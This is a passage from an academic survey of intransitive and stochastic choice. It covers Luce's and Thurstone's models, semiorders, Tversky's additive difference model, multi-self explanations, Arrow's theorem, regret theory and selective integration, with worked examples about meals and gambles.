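Horan (2021), in *Stochastic semi-orders*, puts the threshold at the end of the curve, where the worse option's chance of being picked reaches zero. As in Caliari and Petri's model, a person first discards the noticeably worse options and then picks at random among the rest. Here the random choice follows Luce's rule, so each remaining option's probability is proportional to its weight. Horan explains that this fixes a defect in each of Luce's theories. The semiorder left open how people choose when they notice no difference, and the later rule implied that even a terrible option is sometimes chosen.

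Suppose a person picks A over B two times in three, B over C two times in three, and A over C always. The semiorder contains one strict preference, A over C. Her choices in the other two pairs imply that A has twice the weight of B and B twice the weight of C, so A has four times the weight of C. Luce's rule alone would therefore predict that she picks C over A one time in five, but she never does.

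No experiment can show that a probability is exactly zero. If someone never picks C in 30 attempts, her true rate could still be nearly 10%. A cut-off at 75% is easier to estimate.

### Pairs that are hard to compare

An example that Luce and Suppes attribute to the statistician Leonard Savage suggests that the noise varies between pairs, contrary to what we have assumed so far. A child cannot decide between a bicycle and a pony. The shopkeeper brings out a second bicycle, identical except that it has a bell. The child still cannot decide between this bicycle and the pony, but immediately chooses it over the plain one. This is impossible in Case V, because if the plain bicycle and the pony are each chosen half the time, they have equal utility, and the bicycle with the bell should be chosen over the pony as often as over the plain bicycle.

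Tversky and Russo found the same pattern in 1969, when they asked prison inmates in Michigan to pick the larger of two rectangles. With the same difference in area, the inmates were right 85% of the time when the shapes were similar and 67% when they were not. He and Natenzon (2023), in *Moderate Utility*, allow for this by dividing the gap in utility by a distance between the options:

p(x,y) = F((u(x) − u(y)) / d(x,y)).

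F is a rising curve such as Φ, and d(x,y) is larger when the options are less alike. If F is Φ, the unlike rectangles must be about 2.4 times as far apart as the similar ones. Thurstone's correlated errors are a special case. If the child overrates cycling today, she overrates both bicycles equally, and the error cancels when she compares them.

The better option still wins more than half the time, because the distance changes the size of the fraction but not its sign. He and Natenzon also require d to behave like an ordinary distance, so the distance from A to C is never more than the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. They prove that p(A,C) is then never below the smaller of p(A,B) and p(B,C), which keeps the rate of cycles at or below a quarter. Without this requirement, someone could pick A over B and B over C almost every time but A over C barely more than half the time,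 and nearly half her rounds would be cycles.

Two papers from 2026 test whether noise depends on which two options are compared. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) starts with an experiment on snacks. Overall, participants chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time and M&M's over Fruit Snacks 58% of the time. From this, Thurstone's model predicts that they would choose KitKat over Fruit Snacks about 88% of the time, but they did so only 61% of the time. This might be because chocolate is hard to compare with fruit.

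But a population in which nobody makes errors could produce the same figures. In Si's example, 58% of people rank KitKat first and Fruit Snacks last, while 39% rank Fruit Snacks first and disagree about the order of the two chocolates. The remaining 3% rank KitKat first, Fruit Snacks second and M&M's last. Si developed a statistical test that allows for differences between people and applied it to the snack data and to an experiment on judging images. In both cases, these differences explained the results better than difficulty of comparison did.

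*An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences* applies Case V to a group in which each person judged each pair once, and Thurstone had warned that this kind of pooling is safe only if the group is not "split in some curious way". Pooling may also have affected the rectangle judgments. If some inmates overestimated tall shapes and others wide ones, the group would make more mistakes on unlike shapes even if nobody found them harder to compare. Si's result shows that pooled choices are weak evidence that noise varies between pairs, though it does not show that noise is the same for every pair.

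Mezzadri and Woodford (2026) avoid the problem in *Sources of imprecision in integrated value comparisons* by giving everyone the same task in several forms. Their 112 participants saw seven pairs of numbers in quick succession, with one number on the left and one on the right, and then picked the side with the higher average. The numbers on each side stayed the same across conditions, and only the pairing changed. For example, the numbers 20, 50 and 80 might appear opposite 22, 49 and 84, or opposite 49, 84 and 22. Participants were more accurate when the paired numbers were close in value.

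The pairing of the numbers affected people's choices, so they must have been comparing the numbers pair by pair rather than forming a separate impression of each side. Even in a task with a right answer, then, they had no single estimate of each option. Some participants' choices were best explained by large gaps within a pair adding more noise. Others' were best explained by their weighting large and small gaps differently, which is a bias that repetition does not remove. The model that best predicted choices included both effects.

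### What noise cannot excuse

Without restrictions on the noise, no data could refute a stable utility function, because every inconsistent choice could be an error. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) makes this point about expected utility theory, which cannot be tested on random choices until the theorist specifies how the randomness works. Thurstone noticed the same problem in the general version of his model, where every pair may have its own correlation and there are therefore always more unknowns than observations.

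Case V is much more restrictive. With ten options, it has to account for 45 choice probabilities using nine gaps in utility, measured in units of σ. Three options are enough to test it. If someone picks A over B 64% of the time and B over C 64% of the time, they should pick A over C 76% of the time, and a steady rate of 55% or 95% would refute the model. Case V also rules out the adviser's pattern, in which each place beat the next 20 times out of 30. Such counts are most likely if the three places are equally good, and even then they would arise by chance only about once in 8,000 attempts.

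Thurstone's model can fit random data well, so a good fit is not strong evidence for it. Revelle, who wrote a program for fitting the model, ran it on 100 random rankings and got an almost perfect fit. In random rankings, each option beats any other about half the time, and the model reproduces this by giving all the options nearly the same utility. Researchers should therefore test whether the model predicts choices that they did not use to fit it.

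The exact curve also matters. Cavagnaro and Regenwetter (2023), in *Probabilistic Choice Induced by Strength of Preference*, call the normal and logistic curves convenience assumptions and examine what follows from assuming only that people are more likely to pick an option the more strongly they prefer it. They consider three gambles: a 10% chance of $100, a 50% chance of $40 and a certain $25. A hypothetical person who likes risk and one who dislikes it have choice probabilities in the same order, so we cannot tell from the order which person we have observed. A researcher who fitted a normal curve might still get a precise answer, but only because of the assumed curve.

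### Randomising on purpose

Some people may vary their choices because they want to. When Agranov and Ortoleva asked subjects to choose between the same two lotteries three times in a row, most still switched, and 79% of those who did said afterwards that they had done so deliberately. Many of them mentioned hedging or diversification. Subjects could also pay a small fee to have a coin toss decide between the lotteries, and 29% did so at least once.

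Agranov and Ortoleva argue that errors cannot explain why people switch answers when the same question is immediately repeated, because someone who has just valued two lotteries has no reason to value them again. This assumes that people keep their first valuations. If they value the lotteries anew each time, the noise view predicts switching here too, as Agranov and Ortoleva acknowledge. Participants' payments to have a coin flip decide for them are harder to explain as errors.

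Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*, accept that some people like to randomise but deny that this is the usual reason for inconsistent choices. Agranov and Ortoleva had reported that gaps in utility did little to predict whether people switched their choices once "hard" questions were separated from "easy" ones. But the lotteries differed in expected value by at most $7.25 in the hard questions and at least $15 in the easy ones, so separating the questions this way had already accounted for most of the effect of the gaps.

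In an experiment by Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, 103 people chose between the lotteries in each of 37 pairs four times, with the repetitions spread out. They chose inconsistently on 19% of pairs. The researchers estimated each person's utility function from a separate set of choices and found that inconsistency was most common where the two lotteries had similar utilities, as Thurstone's model predicts. Participants then chose a mix of each pair by picking an urn of four balls, with zero to four for one lottery and the rest for the other. If they had been randomising on purpose in the repeated choices, someone who wanted three of the four balls for a lottery should have chosen it about three times in four. The proportions in the urns did not match those in the repeated choices. In another of the researchers' experiments, participants chose a coin toss only 4.5% of the time when it cost money.

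This is good evidence that error explains most switching when repetitions are far apart. The explanation is less clear when people know a question will be repeated or are offered an option to randomise. Agranov and Ortoleva, in *Ranges of Randomization*, offered that option in every question and found that most subjects took it in most questions, even when the value of one alternative varied widely. Adamo and Coricelli, in *Deliberate Stochastic Choice*, tracked people's mouse movements and also interpret the switching as deliberate. Experimenters who want to measure noise should therefore space out the repetitions and not announce them.

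Deliberate randomising is a problem for the noise view because a preferred mixture is not an error. Someone who wants to choose A six times out of ten will keep choosing B the other four, and those choices do not show that she misjudged B. Expected utility theory gives her no reason to want this mixture, because the expected utility of a random choice between A and B lies between their utilities and so cannot exceed the higher one.

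In the model that Agranov and Ortoleva favour, a person can prefer a coin toss between two lotteries to either lottery because she has more than one utility function. Suppose lottery P is worth $10 and lottery Q $4 by one function, and the reverse by another. If she is cautious and judges each lottery by its lower value, both are worth $4 to her. A coin toss between them is worth roughly $7 by either function, so she prefers the toss.

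## Conflict: several utility functions in one person

Someone with more than one utility function need not choose at random. Most people choosing a dinner care about taste, health and cost, and a meal that is good in one respect is often poor in another. On the conflict view, each of these concerns is a separate utility function, called a component or primitive utility, that ranks the meals consistently. Whether the person's choices are consistent depends on how she combines these utilities.

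Suppose she scores three meals out of ten on each component, with cheaper meals scoring higher on cost.

| Meal | Taste | Health | Cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pizza | 9 | 2 | 6 | 17 |
| Salmon | 6 | 9 | 1 | 16 |
| Lentils | 3 | 7 | 9 | 19 |

Pizza beats salmon on taste and cost, salmon beats lentils on taste and health, and lentils beat pizza on health and cost.

### Adding up the scores

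If she gives the three components equal weight, she ranks the meals by their totals, with lentils first, then pizza, then salmon. If taste counts three times as much as each of the others, the totals become 35 for pizza, 28 for salmon and 25 for lentils. With suitable weights, she could have any of the six possible rankings.

But no fixed weights can make her preferences cyclic, because they give each meal a single number. Tversky points out that any rule that gives each option its own number, whether or not it adds scores, produces transitive preferences. If she judged each meal by its worst score, for example, she would rank lentils (3) above pizza (2) and pizza above salmon (1).

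If a person's weights are fixed, her choices would fit an ordinary utility function and show no sign of conflict. If the weights change from day to day, she may pick lentils over pizza on Monday and pizza over lentils on Friday, when she cares more about taste. Her choices on any one day would still form a ranking.

### Counting components

She might prefer whichever meal is better on more components, instead of adding the scores. She then prefers pizza to salmon, salmon to lentils and lentils to pizza, each by two components to one. Her preferences form a strict cycle, even though each component is consistent. This is the paradox of voting that the Marquis de Condorcet discovered in 1785, with components in place of voters.

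May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, argued that we should expect circular preferences when people judge options by many criteria. Since a utility function requires transitivity, he concluded that in many economic situations no utility function describes people's preferences even approximately.

Someone who follows this rule will repeat the same cycle every time, unlike someone whose cycles come from random error. Yet few sets of components produce a cycle. Three components can rank three meals in 216 possible combinations, and only 12 of these give a majority cycle. Each meal has to come last on one of the components, as in the table. Duncan Black studied a case in which such cycles cannot occur. The options lie along a line, such as from the lightest meal to the heaviest, and each component has a favourite point and falls off on either side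 of it. The middle one of any three meals then never comes last, and with an odd number of components the majority preference is transitive.

Counting components also gives her no clear answer when all three meals are on the menu. Vienneau (2010), in *Faustian Agents*, notes that the result of comparing options two at a time depends on the order. Here, she eats whichever meal she leaves until last. If she starts with pizza and salmon, pizza wins and then loses to lentils. If she starts with salmon and lentils, salmon wins and then loses to pizza.

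### Acting on one component at a time

She might instead choose by one component at a time, eating for pleasure one evening and for her health the next. This is a mixture, a model in which each choice follows one of several consistent rankings, picked at random. She picks pizza over salmon when she acts on taste or cost, so if the three components are equally likely, p(pizza, salmon) = 2/3. Likewise, p(salmon, lentils) = 2/3 and p(lentils, pizza) = 2/3.

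As with the adviser, her choice probabilities form a circle although each choice follows a consistent ranking. The circle persists as long as she acts on each component less than half the time, even if the components are not equally likely. If she acted on taste half the time, she would pick pizza over lentils only half the time.

If she draws a new component for every choice, a round of three comparisons produces the cycle of pizza over salmon, salmon over lentils and lentils over pizza with probability 8/27, and the opposite cycle with probability 1/27. Cycles therefore occur in a third of rounds, the highest rate any mixture can reach with independent draws. Thurstone's noise or a threshold with fair coins produces them in at most a quarter of rounds. If she uses one component for the whole round, she never produces a cycle.

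Mixtures of rankings can't produce every set of choice probabilities. Any single ranking agrees with at most two of the three preferences in a cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A), so in a mixture the probabilities of those three choices add up to at most 2. Here they add up to exactly 2. Researchers can test for mixtures by checking whether the sum exceeds 2.

### Weights that change with the pair

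Her weights may also depend on which two meals she is comparing. A large difference in price may catch her attention when a small one would not, so a gap of six points counts for more than twice as much as a gap of three. Suppose she squares each gap, keeps its original sign and adds up the results.

| Comparison | Taste | Health | Cost | Sum | She prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salmon against pizza | −9 | +49 | −25 | +15 | Salmon |
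| Lentils against salmon | −9 | −4 | +64 | +51 | Lentils |
| Pizza against lentils | +36 | −25 | −9 | +2 | Pizza |

Squaring the gap on each component weights that component by the size of its gap. Cost has a weight of 5 when she compares pizza with salmon, 8 for salmon with lentils and 3 for pizza with lentils. The same scores now produce a strict cycle that runs in the opposite direction from the majority cycle.

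This is a case of what Tversky calls the additive difference model. A person prefers x to y when

φ₁(u₁(x) − u₁(y)) + … + φₙ(uₙ(x) − uₙ(y)) > 0,

where u₁ to uₙ are the component utilities and each function φ turns a gap into an advantage. Each φ must be continuous and increasing, and a gap must count as much against one option as it counts for the other.

Tversky proved that this model is rarely transitive. With three or more components, it is transitive only if every advantage is proportional to the gap, which makes the model a sum with fixed weights. With two components, it is transitive if the two functions are the same apart from a change of unit. So if she squared gaps in taste and health and ignored cost, her choices would never form a cycle, because the bigger gap stays bigger after squaring. If the functions do not meet these conditions, some of the possible options must form a cycle,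 though the few that an experimenter offers may not.

Most earlier explanations of cycles assumed that people shift their attention and ignore some of the information in each choice. In the additive difference model, people can use all of it and still have cyclic preferences. Tversky thought it natural to compare options one component at a time, since it is easier to compare two tastes than to weigh taste against health. He expected people's method to depend on how the options are presented. If candidates take turns presenting all their views, voters may form an overall judgement of each, but if the campaign goes issue by issue, voters are more likely to compare the candidates on each issue and add up the differences.

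### A threshold with a second standard

In an extreme version of the additive difference model, a difference has no effect unless it exceeds a threshold. Suppose taste matters most to her, but she ignores taste differences of three points or less and then chooses by health and cost combined. Pizza has 8 points on health and cost, salmon 10 and lentils 16.

Pizza and salmon differ by three points in taste, so she decides by the second standard and prefers salmon to pizza. Salmon and lentils also differ by three, so she prefers lentils to salmon. But pizza and lentils differ by six, which she does notice, so she prefers pizza to lentils, and her preferences form a strict cycle.

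This is a lexicographic semiorder, the rule that Tversky's car buyer resembled. Tversky illustrates it with an employer who cares far more about applicants' intelligence than about their experience. Because IQ scores are not perfectly reliable, the employer treats applicants within three points of each other as equally bright and hires the more experienced one. Each decision is sensible on its own, but the employer may prefer the first applicant to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first. Tversky designed gambles to test whether people's choices would follow this pattern.

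Limited discernibility cannot produce this cycle without conflict. If she had only the threshold on taste, she would prefer pizza to lentils and be indifferent in the other two comparisons. If she put taste first and used health and cost only to break exact ties, she would rank the meals by taste and have no cycle. The cycle also requires a threshold of at least three points but less than six, because taste decides every comparison below that range and the second standard decides every comparison above it.

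With three options, a cycle also requires the second standard to rank them in exactly the reverse order of the first. If taste decided between pizza and salmon, it would also decide between pizza and lentils, where the gap is larger. Pizza would then win twice, and there would be no cycle. If taste decided between salmon and lentils, lentils would lose twice, which also rules out a cycle. So taste can decide only between pizza and lentils, and the second standard must rank lentils above salmon and salmon above pizza. Health alone would not produce this cycle, because salmon is healthier than lentils. People are therefore most likely to show this kind of cycle when the two standards rank the options in opposite orders, as price and quality often do.

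A diner with a lexicographic semiorder strictly prefers each option in her cycle to the one before it, so the money pump works on her as it did on Mr. S.

### Requiring agreement

A more cautious person might prefer one meal to another only if it is at least as good on every component and better on at least one. None of the three meals passes this test against another, so she has no preference among them.

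This lack of preference is different from indifference. Suppose a discount raises pizza's cost score from 6 to 7. She prefers the discounted pizza to the full-price one, but she still has no preference between the discounted pizza and salmon. If she had been indifferent between pizza and salmon, the discount would have made her prefer the pizza. Savage's child, torn between a bicycle and a pony, may likewise have lacked a preference between them and so made no error.

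Preferences of this kind are transitive, so they never form a cycle. If x is at least as good as y on every component, and y is at least as good as z on every component, then x is at least as good as z on every component. Her preferences are not complete, however. Her choices can still form a cycle, because she has to eat something and may toss a coin when her preferences don't rank the options.

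The rule can produce a cycle if the components have gaps. Suppose each component ranks only its two best meals, because she has no opinion about the third in that respect. Taste ranks pizza above salmon, health ranks salmon above lentils, and cost ranks lentils above pizza. If she follows every ranking that no other component opposes, her preferences form a cycle again.

Binder (2014), in *Plural identities and preference formation*, proves that with four or more options, if components have gaps in their rankings, no rule that always follows an unopposed component can avoid cycles for every possible set of components, even if there are only two. Binder also gives a condition under which a person can follow the unopposed components and always have transitive preferences. Whenever one component ranks x above y, and the same or another component ranks y above z, some component must rank x above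 z. The meals break this condition because taste ranks pizza above salmon and health ranks salmon above lentils, but no component now ranks pizza above lentils.

### The person as a small society

Goethe's Faust complains that two souls live in his breast. Otto von Bismarck said that he had "a whole squabbling crowd", which carried on as in a republic (quoted in Vienneau 2009). In 1986 Ian Steedman and Ulrich Krause formalized this comparison in a chapter called *Goethe's Faust, Arrow's Possibility Theorem and the Individual Decision-Taker*. If a person's components are like the members of a small society, she has to combine several rankings into one, which is the problem that the economist Kenneth Arrow studied.

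Arrow asked for a rule that meets five conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out. With components in place of people, they are:

- The rule works for any combination of component rankings.
- It always produces a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- If every component ranks x above y, so does the person.
- Her ranking of x and y depends only on how the components rank x and y.
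- No single component always gets its way.

Arrow proved that with three or more options no rule meets all five conditions. Counting components breaks the second, and always choosing by taste breaks the fifth. Another rule gives each meal points for its position on each component, say three for first, two for second and one for last. This breaks the fourth condition, because moving lentils up or down a ranking can change how pizza compares with salmon. As Vienneau puts it, a person who judges by several incommensurable standards cannot in general have a single overall ranking. Krause calls a person's method of choosing among their rankings their "character".

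Not every condition is obviously reasonable for one person. A dictator is objectionable in a society because other people's wishes have no effect, but nobody is wronged if a woman on a strict diet always ranks meals by health alone. The philosopher Susan Hurley objected to the first condition for a different reason. According to Binder, she argued that Arrow's conditions conflict with the idea that evaluations depend on an option's other features. Lentils score well on cost because they are cheap, so a rule that someone uses to choose among these meals does not also have to work for a ranking on which they are the most expensive. A defender of the condition can reply, as Binder does, that we want a rule that also works for other people, whose components may rank the meals differently.

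A more common reply to Arrow is that components have strengths of preference as well as rankings. Each of the three meals comes first once, second once and last once, so it is hard to see how any fair rule could separate them on rankings alone. The scores do separate them, and with equal weights lentils win.

But the scores help only if a point of taste is worth as much as a point of health. The economist Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that a version of Arrow's result still holds for a society if we can measure how strongly each person prefers one thing to another but can't compare those strengths between people. The same holds for components. Suppose lottery questions establish that, for taste alone, salmon lies exactly halfway between pizza and lentils. Scores of 9 for pizza, 6 for salmon and 3 for lentils fit this answer, but so do 27, 18 and 9. Lentils have the highest total with the first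 set, and pizza does with the second. We can't determine which set to use from preferences about taste alone.

Grades such as "good" and "poor" have the same problem. If we treat her scores as grades and rank the meals by their median grade, lentils get 7 and the other two meals get 6. This method meets Arrow's conditions once we restate them for grades, but it assumes that a given grade means the same for taste as for health. If the standards for awarding grades can differ widely, the grades contain no more information than the rankings.

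Arrow left out strength of preference because he saw no sense in adding one person's utility, "a psychic magnitude in his mind", to another's. This objection seems weaker when both utilities are in the same mind. People trade taste against money whenever they pay more for a better dinner, and if their trade-offs are steady, we can work out the weights from them. Someone who is indifferent between losing two points of taste and losing one point of health must give health twice the weight. The method fails when the weights change with the pair of options being compared, as they did when our diner squared the gaps, because each comparison then implies a different exchange rate. Even steady trade-offs show only the weights a person uses, which may differ from the ones they would like to use.

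### Enough components can explain anything

The more freely we can attribute conflicting components to someone, the less significant it is that they fit her choices. If we see only her choices between pairs and know nothing about her components, two rankings are enough to fit any choices she makes, however many options there are. We can use any ranking and its exact reverse, because one of the two will favour whichever option she picks from a pair.

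*Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales* (Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler, 2002) studies the problem when we see what a person picks from larger sets as well as from pairs. With N options, N rankings can explain any choices. We give each option a ranking that puts it first, and whichever option she picks, we say afterwards that she was following that option's ranking.

N − 1 rankings are always enough. Let b be an option that she does not pick when everything is on offer, and let each of the other N − 1 options have a ranking that puts it first and b second. If she picks an option other than b, that option's ranking explains the choice. If she picks b, at least one other option must be missing from the set, and the missing option's ranking puts b above everything else in the set.

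Two rankings are therefore enough to explain choices among three meals. Suppose our diner's choices from pairs follow the majority cycle, and she takes pizza when all three meals are available. Ranking the meals pizza, salmon, lentils, from best to worst, explains every choice except lentils over pizza, which the reverse ranking explains.

An explanation is more informative when it uses fewer rankings. Kalai and colleagues prove that as the number of options, N, grows, the share of possible choice patterns that fewer than N − 1 rankings can explain falls to zero. So it would be remarkable if two rankings explained someone's choices from every subset of a long menu. Kalai and colleagues propose judging such explanations by the smallest number of rankings that can account for the choices, and consider an explanation less meaningful the more rankings it needs.

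Counting rankings is a crude test, as they admit. Someone who always orders the second-cheapest wine follows one ranking and a simple rule, but their method needs seven rankings to explain her choices from a list of 100 wines. A voter who always picks the median candidate on a left-right scale needs almost as many rankings as there are candidates, although it would be more natural to describe him as balancing two opposite concerns.

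The method works better for a diner described by Luce and the mathematician Howard Raiffa. The diner picks chicken when the only alternative is steak, but steak when the menu also includes frog's legs. Two rankings explain his choices, and it is easy to tell when he uses each, because he takes frog's legs as a sign that the kitchen is good enough to trust with a steak. Similarly, someone might do the most moral thing unless it would harm her own interests too much, and then do what is best for herself. Kalai and colleagues think these explanations are appealing partly because they specify when each ranking applies, and they call for more research on such "structured" explanations.

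Specifying how the components combine is not enough either. *A Theorem on the Construction of Voting Paradoxes (1953)* proves that majority voting among consistent rankings can produce any pattern of preferences. To make someone prefer x to y without affecting any other pair, we can add two components. One ranks x first, y second and the remaining options after them in some order. The other ranks the remaining options first, in the opposite order, and then x and y. The two agree about x and y and cancel out on every other pair. Repeating this for each pair produces any pattern we choose, including cycles.

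Ambrus and Rozen (2015), in *Rationalising Choice with Multi-self Models*, reach a similar conclusion about a broad class of rules for combining components. Even a researcher with a complete theory of how someone's components combine can typically derive no testable predictions without limiting the number of components. Ambrus and Rozen measure irrationality by how often a person's choices violate the principle that an option chosen from a set should also be chosen from any smaller set that contains it. The more components a model has, the more violations it is guaranteed to be able to explain. In an earlier version, *Rationalizing Choice with Multi-Self Models*, Ambrus and Rozen (2012) found that under a further assumption about scale, five components ("reasons") for each violation ("mistake") are almost always enough.

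Ambrus and Rozen therefore want researchers to collect reliable information on how many components people have. For choices between pairs, that number is not enough if the person can switch freely between components, because a ranking and its reverse can explain any choice. Researchers also need evidence about what the components are, or a rule, set in advance, for when each one applies.

For meals, some of that evidence is easy to get. Prices are on the menu, a dietitian can rate the food, and the diner can score its taste before she makes any choices. Once the table is fixed, the rules make different predictions. A sum with fixed weights allows no cycle. Counting components gives a cycle in one direction. Squaring the gaps, or ignoring small differences in taste, gives a cycle in the opposite direction. Acting on a random component gives choice probabilities of two-thirds. Under all of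 these rules, she will never pick a meal that is worse than the alternative on taste, health and cost alike.

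## The opposing view: some preferences really are intransitive

The diner in the last section could have cyclic preferences among meals, but she still had a consistent ranking for taste, another for health and another for cost. Some economists and philosophers deny that a person needs any consistent ranking. On their view, people value an option only in comparison with other options, so someone may be unable to say how much she wants salmon until she knows what else is on the menu. The philosopher Peter Baumann argues in *Rational Intransitive Preferences* (2022) that to desire something is just to prefer having it to not having it, so no amount of desire belongs to one option alone. The decision theorist Peter Fishburn holds in *Nontransitive Preferences* that reasonable people sometimes have cyclic preferences that express "their true feelings".

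Preferences can be purely comparative and still be transitive. A date is late only relative to another date, yet if A is later than B and B is later than C, then A is later than C. The opposing view therefore depends on the stronger claim that how a person compares A with B and B with C does not settle how she compares A with C.

### A number for each pair

If a person has a utility function, u(x) − u(y) measures how strongly she prefers x to y. In *The Nontransitive Consumer*, the economist Wayne Shafer (1974) replaced this difference with a function v(x,y) that depends on both options together. She prefers x if v(x,y) is positive and y if it is negative. Swapping the options changes only the sign, v(y,x) = −v(x,y), so her preferences are always asymmetric.

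Preferences need not be transitive. Suppose v(A,B) measures how strongly a person prefers A to B, and that v(A,B) = 2, v(B,C) = 3 and v(C,A) = 1. All three numbers are positive, so she prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. No utility function could produce these numbers as differences in utility, because u(A) − u(B), u(B) − u(C) and u(C) − u(A) always add up to zero, and here the total is 6.

Tversky's additive difference model is the special case in which v(x,y) is a sum of advantages, one for each component. The sums our diner got by squaring the gaps between her meals were values of v. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also allow for errors. They assume that a person picks x over y when v(x,y) plus a random error is above zero, so some cycles in her choices may come from her preferences and others from noise.

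Without further restrictions, v can fit any set of preferences between pairs, since it has a separate value for each pair. Shafer's function therefore describes cyclic preferences, but it explains them only if we can say where its values come from.

It is also unclear what someone with cyclic preferences should choose when all three options are available. Shafer proved that a shopper with such preferences can still have a well-defined demand, provided that her preferences are continuous and favour mixtures of goods. Fishburn's version for lotteries, which compares two lotteries by averaging v over their possible outcomes, shows how mixing helps. With the numbers above, a lottery that gives A half the time, B a sixth of the time and C a third of the time averages 1/6 × (−2) + 1/3 × 1 = 0 against A, and also averages zero against B and against C. Someone with these preferences therefore prefers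 none of the three options to this lottery, although for each option she prefers one of the others.

### Regret

Regret theory is the best-known account of where the values of v might come from. The economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden proposed it in 1982 and extended it in *Some implications of a more general form of regret theory* (Loomes and Sugden, 1987). Someone who picks one gamble over another may later learn what the other would have paid. If she anticipates how she will feel then, the value she places on a gamble depends on the one she would turn down.

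Humphrey (1998), in *Non-transitive Choice*, used three gambles that depend on the draw of one ticket from a hundred.

| Gamble | Tickets 1–30 | Tickets 31–60 | Tickets 61–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | £18 | £0 | £0 |
| B | £8 | £8 | £0 |
| C | £4 | £4 | £4 |

Suppose £0, £4, £8 and £18 have utilities of 0, 3, 5 and 9 for her. For each group of tickets, she takes the gap in utility between the two prizes, squares it and keeps its sign. She multiplies each result by the group's probability and adds them up.

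| Comparison | Tickets 1–30 | Tickets 31–60 | Tickets 61–100 | Weighted sum | She prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B against A | −16 | +25 | 0 | +2.7 | B |
| C against B | −4 | −4 | +9 | +1.2 | C |
| A against C | +36 | −9 | −9 | +4.5 | A |

Squaring the gaps makes one large regret count for more than two smaller ones that add up to it, an assumption called regret aversion. Passing up £18 for £4 would bother her so much that she takes A over C, even though A has the lowest expected utility of the three. If she did not square the gaps, she would maximise expected utility and her preferences would not form a cycle.

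For gambles of this form, regret aversion can produce a cycle in only one direction. The three sums in the table add up to 8.4, and Humphrey's algebra shows that the total is positive for any regret-averse person. The opposite cycle would require all three sums to be negative, which is impossible if their total is positive.

Regret might also explain why people often choose a safe gamble over a risky one but put a higher price on the risky one. In *Preference Reversal*, Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (1989) suggest that such people may be acting on "consistent, but nontransitive, preferences". Here "consistent" means that the person would make the same choices again. Researchers dispute whether regret produces cycles. Humphrey found some cycles that fitted the theory, but *Risky decision making* (2016) reports that the predicted cycles do not appear in tests.

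A regret-averse person can also prefer one gamble to another when both offer the same prizes with the same chances. Fishburn describes four gambles on four equally likely events. The first pays $10,000, $9,000, $8,000 and $7,000, in that order. The second pays $9,000, $8,000, $7,000 and $10,000, and the others continue the rotation. The first gamble pays more than the second in three of the four events. Someone who picks whichever gamble pays more in most events will therefore prefer the first to the second, the second to the third, the third to the fourth and the fourth to the first. Someone who fears missing $10,000 and getting only $7,000 may have the opposite preferences. Someone who cares only about how much money they might end up with has no reason to prefer any of the gambles to another.

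### A biased procedure that improves accuracy

Cycles can also come from the way people process information. Tsetsos, Moran and colleagues (2016) propose in *Economic irrationality is optimal during noisy decision making* that people use selective integration, which means comparing options one attribute at a time and giving less weight to the lower value. Suppose an employer scores three job candidates on intelligence, motivation and experience. A scores 1, 2 and 3, B scores 3, 1 and 2, and C scores 2, 3 and 1, so each has a total of 6. If the employer halves the lower score in each comparison, A beats B by 0.5 + 2 + 3 = 5.5 to 3 + 0.5 + 1 = 4.5. By the same method, B beats C and C beats A.

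Throwing away information in this way can make people more accurate if random error enters late, while they are adding up the scores. Suppose one candidate scores 5, 6 and 7, for a true total of 18, and another scores 4, 5 and 6, for a true total of 15. If the error gives the difference between the totals a standard deviation of 10, the employer picks the better candidate 62% of the time. Halving the lower score in each pair widens the gap from 3 to 10.5, and the employer is then right 85% of the time.

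The method sometimes picks the worse option. A candidate with scores of 8, 4 and 4 is slightly better overall than one with three 5s, but loses by 12 to 12.5 after the halving. In simulations by Tsetsos and colleagues, the benefit outweighed these errors when there was late noise, and the best amount of discounting rose with the late noise. With no late noise, it was best to count every score in full. The researchers acknowledge that amplifying both options' scores equally might work even better, but assume that limits on the brain's energy and processing prevent this.

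Four experiments tested 93 people in total. In the first, 28 people watched two streams of nine bars each, shown in pairs every 400 milliseconds, and earned money for picking the stream with the higher average. In some trials the averages were equal, but one stream had the taller bar in six of the nine pairs. People picked that stream about 62% of the time. They also favoured streams whose heights varied more, which counting the taller bars does not explain.

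The next two experiments tested whether people discount the lower bars because they are rushed or have too little information. Slowing the bars to one pair a second left the effect about the same (17 people), and showing twelve pairs instead of six made it stronger (27 people).

The fourth experiment tested transitivity directly. Twenty-one people chose between pairs of the same three candidates, with 162 choices for each pair, and each candidate's bars had the same total height. Eleven people showed a statistically significant circle, picking A over B, B over C and C over A each more than half the time. Only three people had probabilities for these three choices that added up to significantly more than 2, the most that a mixture of consistent rankings allows. Tsetsos and colleagues consider this second test too conservative, because noise in people's choices can hide a real circle.

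In all four experiments, people with more estimated late noise also discounted the lower values more, with correlations between 0.52 and 0.81. *Clarifying the role of an unavailable distractor in human multiattribute choice* reports a similar correlation. These correlations fit the idea that people discount to protect themselves against noise, but they do not show that people adjust their discounting to their level of noise.

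These results are better evidence that people used an intransitive procedure than that they had intransitive preferences. Everyone was trying to pick the stream with the higher average, and "higher average than" is transitive. Their choices formed circles when the averages were equal and no choice was wrong. When the averages differed, people made more mistakes if the better stream had the higher value in fewer of the pairs, and these mistakes could cost them money. An observer who inferred from these choices that people valued streams that were higher more often would have been wrong about what they wanted.

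This is harder to say about a choice between holidays, because there is no true average to appeal to. If a traveller always plays down the worse weather and the worse food when she compares destinations, her comparisons may be the only evidence of what she prefers. A defender of consistent preferences has to show that the traveller would regard playing these down as a mistake if someone pointed it out.

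### Fred's lunch

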